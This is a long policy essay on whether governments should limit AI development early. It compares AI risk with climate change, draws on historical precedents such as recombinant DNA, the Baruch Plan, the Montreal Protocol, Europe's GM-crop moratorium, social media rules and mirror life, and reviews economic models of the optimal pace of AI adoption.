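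Climate forecasts also rest on a mature physical theory. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* notes that scientists agree that people are warming the planet, though they still disagree about how fast and how far it will warm. AI experts disagree about more basic questions. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris what future AI summits must learn from climate change* cites the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, in which 96 experts acknowledged that some people thought risks such as loss of control were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years.

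Disputed forecasts weaken the premise that the technology could cause serious harm, though less than one might think. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* cites the political scientist Bentley Allan, who found that climate scientists won governments' attention while large uncertainties remained, by presenting warming as a security problem with uncertain but potentially catastrophic consequences. AI researchers are now trying something similar. However, climate scientists already understood the greenhouse effect, and nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how people might lose control of an AI system.

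Agreement among experts would not guarantee action. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), worries that developers might keep deploying highly capable AI agents even if it were common knowledge that methods for keeping them safe were inadequate. He sees "many disanalogies" with climate change, including that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, but he still finds the comparison "sobering". If the first accidents were small enough to recover from, traceable harm would weaken the case for acting early, because it would help legislators agree on a rule afterwards.

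### Who has to act, and how soon

Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that this might make AI the more tractable problem, "at least for now". *Taking control* (2023) adds that advanced AI needs expensive, physically concentrated computing hardware, which gives governments a natural place to intervene. These conditions may not last, which strengthens the case for acting early. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, who warn that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead lists the diversity of actors as one reason AI is a harder problem than climate change. That seems right about AI's users, but not about the developers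 who train the largest models.

Having few AI developers to regulate helps less if regulation works only when all of them comply. If nine of ten equal emitters halve their emissions, the total falls by 45 percent and warming slows. With ten AI developers, the effect of stopping nine depends on the type of danger. If each independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping nine cuts the overall risk from about 18 percent to 2 percent. But if any system above a certain level of capability would escape control, stopping nine only delays the catastrophe until the tenth developer reaches that level.

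The difference in speed mostly favours acting early. Warming amounts to a few degrees over a century, while some experts expect the worst dangers from AI within years, so there may not be time for research to settle the matter first. The shorter timescale also removes much of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus over discounting. Damage of $1,000 five years from now is worth about $784 today at a discount rate of 5 percent and $933 at 1.4 percent, but over a century the choice between those rates matters far more. The discount rate would still matter a great deal to anyone weighing the loss of all later generations.

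*Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2024) compares climate change and AI on eight attributes, including scientific certainty, path dependence and cost. Ojanen concludes that climate change might be harder to govern because it sets the interests of present and future generations more clearly against each other. If the danger from AI is close, restraint would protect most of the people who have to make sacrifices for it. Ojanen recommends precaution in both cases because crossing a climate tipping point and losing control of an advanced AI system could each be irreversible.

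The benefits of AI are the clearest reason for hesitation. Governments can ask people to give up coal because solar panels also make electricity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the existence of alternatives among the conditions that let governments agree to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Advanced AI may have no substitute. *Notes from the other existential risk* remarks that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's developers are pursuing benefits on that scale. A limit on AI development could therefore sacrifice much more than a limit on carbon. How much more depends on whether the benefits require the riskiest systems. Bengio and colleagues would exempt small, predictable models and focus on the few most powerful ones. The smaller models could substitute for the riskiest systems if they could do most of the useful medical research.

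### Critics of the comparison

Some critics think the comparison does harm. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons and climate change "is distorting the conversation about regulation". Climate campaigners are divided. Prideaux (2026) objects in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE* that an imagined apocalypse captivates people more than a real one that is already destroying homes and lives. McKibben (2026) still considers the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat in *A human environmentalism*, but would also "pull the plug" on AI.

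*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers a similar complaint, that distant AI dangers distract from present ones. It argues that awareness of one danger draws attention to others like it. That may be true of the public, but legislators have limited time, so a bill on one subject can displace a bill on another.

*Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website sceptical of climate science, argues that national interests lead governments to exaggerate the danger from the climate and dismiss the danger from AI. The workshop participants described nearly the opposite pressure on the IPCC, from governments that preferred low estimates.

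The blogger act65 (2025) rejects the comparison in more detail. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that cooperation on the climate gets easier with time, while cooperation on artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not. AGI means AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people. The table ranks the outcomes for one country or company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| What it does | What its rival does | Climate at first, and AGI throughout | Climate later |
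|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Goes ahead | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Goes ahead | 1 | 1 |

At first, polluting is the better choice whatever the rival does. As damage to the climate mounts, polluting becomes less attractive, and holding back becomes the best choice for anyone who expects others to do the same. act65 thinks this shift will not happen with AGI, because a lead in AI grows with use, the loser may get no second round, and outsiders cannot easily see safety failures. If so, a government gains nothing by waiting for cooperation to get easier, and this difference from climate change strengthens the case for acting early.

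act65 also gives the main counterargument, which is that the prize may be illusory if a developer who races is likely to lose control of what it builds. Suppose the ranks were actual payoffs, and losing control were worth 1. With a probability p of losing control, racing against a rival who holds back would be worth 4 − 3p. That is less than the 3 from holding back if p is above one third. Racing would still be the better reply to a rival who races, so each side would need some assurance about the other. Evidence of danger could therefore do for AI what visible damage is supposed to do for the climate.

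Visible damage probably did not prompt much action on climate change. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced nothing like a proportionate response, and the fall in the price of solar power probably helped more.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* comes closest to using the comparison to argue against haste. It recommends a long-term approach because climate diplomacy made great progress step by step, from the first world climate conference in 1979 to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. On that schedule, AI talks that began in 2026 would produce their equivalent of the Kyoto Protocol in 2044. That approach suits a problem that worsens gradually. If the danger from AI is only a few years away, governments would need rules they can adopt alone or in small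 groups while they negotiate.

Wigley and colleagues argued for cutting emissions later, when better technology would make it cheaper. Someone could also argue for regulating AI later, since methods for making AI safe may improve too. But like solar power, these methods will not improve just because time passes, so the argument supports waiting only if somebody does the research in the meantime.

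### What an analogy can establish

The climate record is a counterexample to the general rule that governments should never act on a forecast before the damage is plain. Anyone who defends that rule has to explain why it would have been good advice about carbon dioxide. The record can also suggest what to check with AI, such as whether companies' private findings match their public statements.

The climate comparison cannot show how likely an AI catastrophe is, when a rule must be in force, or how valuable the benefits postponed by a limit would be. Two people who agree about everything in climate policy could still reasonably disagree about limiting AI if one put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand, and only evidence about AI can narrow that gap.

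## What happened when other technologies were limited early, or late?

Fossil fuels already powered most of the world's economies when scientists began to warn about climate change. Limits on other technologies have come both early and late. Biologists paused one kind of experiment about a year after it became possible, while no national government barred children from social media until Facebook was more than twenty years old.

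### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could splice a gene from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually put the gene into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying a cancer gene or resistance to antibiotics might escape from a laboratory and spread. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was.

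On 26 July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most agreed that the work should resume under strict precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

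The guidelines soon looked too strict. NIH scientists tested something close to a worst case by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH was slow to respond, partly because the guidelines included no good way to revise them, so a proposal to loosen them could look like a violation. It then relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most, and nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA.

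If the danger was never real, the pause prevented nothing, though it may still have been a sensible precaution in 1974. Scientists learned little about the risk during the seven-month moratorium. They learned most of what they needed afterwards, by experimenting in sealed laboratories. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended Asilomar, wondered how anyone could discover the real danger without experimenting and accepting some minimum of risk. Containment addressed this problem because researchers could destroy a dangerous bacterium before it escaped. In the two-period example given earlier, containment lowers the chance that a mistake is permanent, which makes waiting less important.

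Historians have questioned whether the scientists put safety before ambition. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how the same gene-splicing experiment alarmed some scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright has argued that political and commercial pressure did as much as evidence to relax the rules. The conference organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The participants had a lot to gain from a short pause that ended on their own terms, especially if it kept legislators from writing the rules. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that researchers would accept a long pause.

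### The atomic bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its leaders knew this monopoly would end, but not when. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven proposals for controlling atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, starting with those of the physicist Niels Bohr. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the best-known one to the United Nations on 14 June 1946.

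Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy from the uranium mine onwards and inspected every country for violations. The United States would have destroyed its own bombs, but only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build any (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Baruch also wanted automatic punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and proposed banning and destroying the bombs before setting up controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not succeed without Soviet consent.

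The first Soviet reactor had started up six days before that vote. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised the US government. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. So even a government with a large intelligence service and experience building such bombs misjudged how long its monopoly would last.

Historians disagree about whether agreement was ever possible. Some blame Baruch. The earlier American report on which he based his plan had deliberately avoided enforcement and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that kept him from having a bomb. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* describes the Soviet programme as already far along in 1946. Bohr had wanted to approach Stalin before the first bomb was ready, but Churchill and Roosevelt refused. Soviet spies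 were already reporting on the project. The chance to prevent a nuclear arms race may have passed well before Baruch spoke, or may never have existed.

Some controls were still possible after the failure. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers the plan an ancestor of modern nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting material to weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. The knowledge of how a bomb works can't be erased, but governments have been able to control enriched uranium and plutonium, which are still hard to produce.

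### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

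Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the treaty imposed large short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers". The original terms required countries to halve their consumption and production of five major chlorofluorocarbons from 1986 levels by 1999 (EARTH Magazine, *Benchmarks*). This would have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere without stopping it.

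The Montreal Protocol succeeded because governments kept tightening it. It required them to review the science and the available technology periodically. A faster timetable for a chemical already on the list automatically binds every member, according to the EPA, the American environmental agency. By 2008 the list had grown to 96 chemicals. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that countries had phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances by 2010, and the EPA expects the ozone layer to heal fully near the middle of this century. The damage is therefore reversible, but only over decades, because nobody can remove CFCs from the upper atmosphere. There was no obvious last moment to act, though every year of delay meant more skin cancer.

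The common explanation for the treaty's success, that industry already had cheap substitutes, is only partly true. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont, which had a quarter of the CFC market, identified a replacement called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the company cut back this research when the threat of regulation faded. In March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

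DeSombre, a scholar of environmental politics, notes that when negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began, both the harm and the cost of action were uncertain. Edward Parson found in his history of the treaty that many of the cheap alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals came after it, because companies then had a reason to look for them. The negotiators knew that substitutes were possible but did not yet have a full set. Some of the substitutes, called HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to cut their use.

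### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Farmers in North and South America began growing genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. The European Union approved its last GM crop for planting in October 1998, and in June 1999 its governments announced that they would allow no new GM products until they had updated their 1990 rules. No law imposed this halt, so people call it a de facto moratorium. Many Europeans feared that GM crops would harm their health or wildlife, and Britain's outbreak of mad cow disease had recently damaged their trust in food regulators.

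Governments had tied the EU moratorium to new rules they had promised, so even reassuring experiments would not have ended it. GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001* reports that after governments agreed one new law in late 2000, they wanted to see further proposals before they considered lifting the moratorium. Approvals resumed in 2004, but the EU had only 130,571 hectares of GM crops in 2017, according to IFOAM EU, an organic farming association, while the world had 185 million in 2016.

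Research suffered too. Mitchell (2003), in *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, reported that field trials in the EU had fallen by 87 percent since 1998. But Britain used the pause to run large farm trials, which found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape than in conventional fields, but more in fields of GM maize. The difference came mainly from the herbicides farmers used with each crop. Findings like these can justify waiting, but the moratorium treated GM crops alike even though the trials showed that their effects differed.

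Estimates of what the restrictions cost vary widely, partly because they count different things.

- BioWorld (2003) reported an estimate that three GM crops would have raised European farm income by more than €1 billion. The researchers released it at a biotechnology industry convention.
- The Genetic Literacy Project's *EU's refusal to permit GMO crops led to millions of tons* (2021) describes an analysis that blames the lack of GM crops for 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 7.5 percent of the emissions of European farming.
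- ICABR's *Report on the repercussions associated with traceability* (2024) puts the cost to the EU of each further year's delay at €61 million for potatoes and €337 million for tomatoes, leaving aside the effects of labelling and of keeping crops separate.
- The Genetic Literacy Project's *Cost of GMO bans* (2023) covers bans worldwide and gives a figure of $69 billion in lost output in 2019, with sub-Saharan Africa hit hardest.

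The last figure does not reflect Europe's decision alone. But the political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that African governments followed Europe's example and feared losing access to its market. If he is right, much of the harm fell on people who had no say in Europe's decision.

Agricultural economists have also applied option-value reasoning to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. They estimated that the moratorium cost about €169 million a year in forgone private benefits, but found that it was still correct if the average household valued the possible irreversible harm at about one euro a year or more. That threshold seems low, so a large total loss does not by itself prove that the pause was a mistake. The calculation does not help decide how long a pause should last once evidence starts to arrive.

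The American government thought the EU's moratorium on GM crops had nothing to do with safety. Times Higher Education's *Biotech Crops* (2006) reproduces the government's claim that the EU had acted on "political concerns". A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, but it did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

Europe's restriction has itself been hard to reverse, because a government can lift a moratorium quickly but cannot bring back an industry that has left. In 2003 Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre in Edinburgh, predicted that multinational companies would probably move their research headquarters out of Europe if they saw no market there. The German firm BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012.

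### Social media

Section 230, the most important early law on social media, protected the companies. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post because the service moderated what people wrote. Cox (2022), in *Section 230 Retrospective*, explains that the ruling rewarded an "anything goes" policy, since a company that tried to enforce civil behaviour took on unlimited risk. Cox, then a congressman, co-wrote Section 230, which became law in 1996 and gave online services broad immunity both for what users post and for removing it.

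Congress passed Section 230 as a small part of a telecommunications law, and few people noticed. Facebook was founded eight years later, so legislators could not have considered what its algorithms might do to teenagers. *Correcting a Persistent Myth About the Law that Created the Internet* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) gives the usual account, that Section 230 made the business models of social media possible.

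In *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary*, Goldman (2026) disputes part of that account. Copyright law still made moderation risky after 1996. Congress partly fixed this in 1998, and the courts took several more years to settle the matter. Cox complains that some courts have since extended the immunity to platforms that seem complicit in illegal acts. If so, Americans had several chances to choose differently while the industry was still small, rather than giving up control in a single vote.

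Congress can at any time amend Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. It has significantly narrowed that immunity only once, in 2018, for sites that promote or facilitate prostitution and sex trafficking. Thousands of websites now depend on the law. A permissive rule can therefore become as hard to reverse as an established technology.

Governments have recently tried to restrict social media use. In December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study that surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and again three months later. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent of adolescents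 said they had used a fake account, and up to 29 percent had used somebody else's.

The regulator's larger survey, of more than 4,000 people, also found that over eight in ten teenagers were still on social media after three months, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Its report attributed this to weak age checks. Only about two-thirds of the adolescents in the Newcastle study had met any age check, and often the check just asked for their age.

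It is too soon to call Australia's teen social media ban a failure. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use would have risen in both groups without the ban, the small fall understates its effect. The researchers think the full effect may take years to appear. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* that the government wants tougher enforcement. Irish Legal News reports in *UK government announces social media ban for under 16s* that a British ban for under-16s, covering up to 200 platforms, is due to start in May 2027.

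So the political window had not closed, even after two decades, and it may be wider now than in 1996, when few people were worried. Enforcement is difficult because millions of teenagers already have friends on the platforms and good reasons to evade the age checks. Whether an earlier age limit would have worked better is uncertain. Since 2000, American law has restricted websites from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, but many children gave a false age.

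### Mirror life

Most molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. Mirror life would be an organism, most likely a bacterium, built entirely from the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). WHO thinks the ability to make mirror life is at least ten years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, gives a range of ten to thirty years.

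In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to recognise ordinary molecules, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would not work on it either. Doctors might eventually develop treatments for people, but probably not for every wild plant and animal at risk. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

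The benefits are also unusually small. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already synthesise them without a living organism. Such small benefits greatly strengthen the case for waiting. If the harmless technology in the two-period example yielded 1 per period instead of 10, waiting would be better once the chance of harm exceeded one in sixty-one, rather than one in seven.

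The warning also identifies why control might get harder. United Nations University, summarising a brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, notes that progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and so increase the number of people able to attempt it. According to the 2024 warning, nobody is believed to be trying now. A ban today would therefore interrupt no one's experiments, but a ban in ten years might close laboratories and end careers.

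Most restrictions on mirror-life research are still voluntary. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium and that several charitable funders have promised not to pay for such work. The strongest official step is in the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. The policy bars federal funding for several kinds of dangerous research, and its third footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. It does not ban privately funded work, and doing so would take a new law. It also exempts research done purely on computers unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now.

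Part of the disagreement is about which research to limit. Hardly anyone defends making a mirror bacterium, but the steps towards it include useful chemistry. WHO reports that some scientists would set the limit at the mirror ribosome, the machine that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and regulating key technologies only after more discussion. At a National Academies workshop, individual speakers suggested that natural barriers might prevent a self-replicating mirror organism, and that it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk. If natural barriers do prevent it, a ban on making the organism would have almost no downside, but an early ban on ribosome research could still block the development of some useful medicines.

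### How people choose their precedents

These six cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often early limits are wise. Writers remember warnings that came true and restrictions that caused serious harm, but they seldom write about warnings that didn't come true and caused little harm.

Histories of technology can make early warnings look more reliable than they were. If ten of a hundred warnings were correct, historians might write about all ten, and about five of the false alarms that led to costly bans. Someone who read all fifteen histories would conclude that two warnings in three are correct, when the true figure is one in ten. The bias can also run the other way. If a little-noticed early rule prevents a disaster, historians have no disaster to write about, and people may later remember the rule as unnecessary.

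More systematic counts of cases have the same problem. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms, and judged that only four were false alarms. This is good evidence that critics have used the term carelessly, but it does not establish how common false alarms are, because the list included only cases that somebody had thought worth arguing about, and the evidence on some of them was still incomplete.

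Advocates also choose the examples that support their side. Someone who wants an early rule can cite the ozone layer while an opponent cites GM crops, and both can be accurate. A fairer method would be to choose a whole class of technologies, such as every chemical that regulators reviewed in a given decade, before looking at the outcomes.

Even with a fair sample, we would still have to work out what would otherwise have happened. This is easiest for ozone, because the damage follows from well-understood chemistry. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues estimated that if CFC production had grown by 3 percent a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. We can't calculate how Stalin would have answered a gentler plan than Baruch's, or what American teenagers would be like if Congress had rejected Section 230.

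### Which limits held?

Early limits seem to work best when few people have to comply, cheap substitutes exist, or it is clear what the rule forbids. The six cases only partly fit this pattern.

| Case | Few actors | Good substitute | Clear boundary | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | No, but the pause was short | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Yes | No | Mostly | Never took effect |
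| Ozone, 1987 | Yes, among producers | Some, with more later | Yes | Yes |
| GM crops, 1998 | Yes, among seed companies | Yes, ordinary crops | Yes | Yes |
| Australian social media ban, 2025 | Few platforms, but many users | No | Disputed | Weakly so far |
| Mirror life, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for most uses | Only for the finished organism | Too early to tell |

Having few actors makes negotiation easier, but it does not give them a reason to agree. The atomic bomb is the clearest example. Only two governments really mattered in 1946, and uranium mines and bombs are fairly easy to define. But an agreement would have required the Soviet Union to submit to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs. The scientists at Asilomar, by contrast, wanted much the same thing, which was to resume their research without causing an epidemic or provoking Congress.

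Substitutes matter most when a limit is meant to last. Biologists could go without some experiments for seven months, but people were not going to give up refrigerators. The ozone case suggests that governments can set a limit before every substitute is cheap, because a credible limit can lead companies to develop them. This works only if a substitute is physically possible, as chemists in 1987 had good reason to think.

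All three limits that clearly held had a fairly clear boundary. But a clear boundary is a better guide to whether a rule will hold than to whether anyone should adopt it. Europe's moratorium was easy to enforce but may have done more harm than good, and the recombinant DNA rules may have prevented no harm at all. Ozone is the only one of the six cases with strong evidence both that people obeyed the limit and that it prevented great damage.

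Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of three conditions. People probably first noticed the pattern in cases like these, so finding it here is a weak test. Two arms treaties outside the list had opposite results. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army relied on them, and the ban seems to have held. Few armies wanted such lasers badly, and they had plenty of other weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. There were few governments to watch and the ban was clear enough, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories.

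## Does slowing AI down teach us what we need to know?

The biologists who paused gene-splicing in 1974 learned little about its dangers until they resumed work in sealed laboratories. Slowing AI down raises the same difficulty, because waiting for information makes sense only if the information will come. Economists who have modelled the question disagree about whether it will. In one model, society learns about AI's dangers as time passes, so it should adopt AI gradually over several decades. In another, people discover the harms only by using AI, so delay mostly postpones learning about them.

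### If time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the disaster arrives at a random date, and from then on every sector using the technology suffers damage each year. Some of those sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot.

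Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If they put the probability of a disaster at μ, that figure changes at a yearly rate of

−λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, if there is going to be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent and set λ at 5 percent a year. The estimate then falls to about 8 percent after twenty years and 3 percent after forty.

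A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. Write Q for the quality of each technology and g for its growth rate, with O for old and N for new. Let ρ be the discount rate, η the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and δ the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

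Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on, namely the output it would have had from the old technology plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

In the main example, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the new one by 2.6 or 3.8 percent, and the discount rate is 4 percent. In the slower case, the new technology is about 13 percent better than the old one after twenty years. The expected loss is 11 percent of the old technology's output in the least dangerous sector and 78 percent in the most dangerous, so only the safest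 sectors should have switched by then.

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

The better technology starts to spread sooner but takes longer to reach the whole economy. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. First, they assume a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so damage grows as fast as the technology does. Second, when most of the benefits lie in a much richer future, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. In their formula, a stuck sector's yearly damage is multiplied by 71 if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and by 500 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

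That second multiplier is so large because 3.8 percent is close to the discount rate of 4 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, under the same condition, the faster-improving technology is in use everywhere after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36, so the paradox disappears. The paradox also depends on the damage being large, since Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster improvement calls for faster adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output. The finding that adoption should be gradual is more robust than the dates or the paradox.

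A more basic weakness is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched to the new technology. In the slower case, nobody uses it for the first eighteen years, yet people lower their estimate of the danger from 20 percent to about 9 over that period. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They leave learning through use to future work.

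### Taxes and closed sectors

Firms will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's first remedy is a tax on use, equal to the expected damage to everyone else. Suppose a sector could do damage worth three times its output but would bear only a third of it. In the slower case, the right tax starts at about 71 percent of the sector's output and falls to 30 percent after twenty years without a disaster.

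Setting a separate tax for each sector takes a lot of information, but a uniform tax would delay every sector and could still leave a harmful one among the first to adopt AI. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-made disinformation that does great harm to democracy. It would adopt AI early because its own losses would be small.

The alternative is to close the most dangerous sectors to the technology until a set date and leave the others free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind always improves on having no regulation, and that combining it with a tax is better still. The government must know roughly which sectors are most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because the European Union's AI Act already singles out high-risk uses.

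Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are less hopeful about taxes. They find that taxes cannot produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each developer expects. They prefer a two-stage decision. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial it approves or withdraws the system.

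All of these measures regulate use or release. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology keeps improving while society waits, which is partly why waiting sacrifices little. A limit on development would stop some of that improvement, so the model does not directly support one.

### If only use reveals it

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that learning depends on adoption. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in time equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. A government that starts with a 20 percent estimate that AI is harmful, and sees no harm after people have adopted half of all possible uses, will lower its estimate to 11 percent. If nobody adopts AI, the estimate stays at 20 percent however long the government waits.

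The earlier two-period example illustrates this effect. In it, a technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and it yields 10 per period if harmless and loses 30 if harmful. With a study under way, waiting was worth 8 and irreversible adoption was worth 4. If only use can reveal the harm, waiting brings no information and is worth only 2, so adopting now is better.

If the government can withdraw a harmful technology, adopting now is worth 10, as before, and adoption can be worthwhile even with an expected loss at first. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the first period loses 2 on average, but the second gains 7 on average because the government keeps the technology only if it proves harmless. With these payoffs, trying the technology is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 40 percent.

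Where adoption is irreversible, allowing every use at once is not the best policy either. If the chance of discovery rises in step with use, as Gans assumes, the government should start with two-thirds of all possible uses, which is worth about 4.7. It then has a two-in-three chance of discovering any harm, and can keep the remaining third of uses free of it. At a 28 percent chance of harm, a government that simply compared averages would reject the technology permanently. Starting with about 43 percent of uses is slightly better than rejection, because the government could allow the rest if the news is good.

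Gans compares each case with one in which nobody can learn anything. In his table, an optimist is a government that would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is one that would not.

| How people learn about harm | Effect on early use if it is reversible | Effect on early use if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More | Less for an optimist, often more for a pessimist |
| By research over time | None | Less for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

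In the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, Gans concludes that learning through use "generally favours acceleration of AI adoption", but his table gives a more qualified result. An optimistic government that cannot undo its decision should go more slowly when it expects to learn, whichever way it learns. The case for acceleration is strongest when mistakes are reversible, which is also when there is little reason to regulate early.

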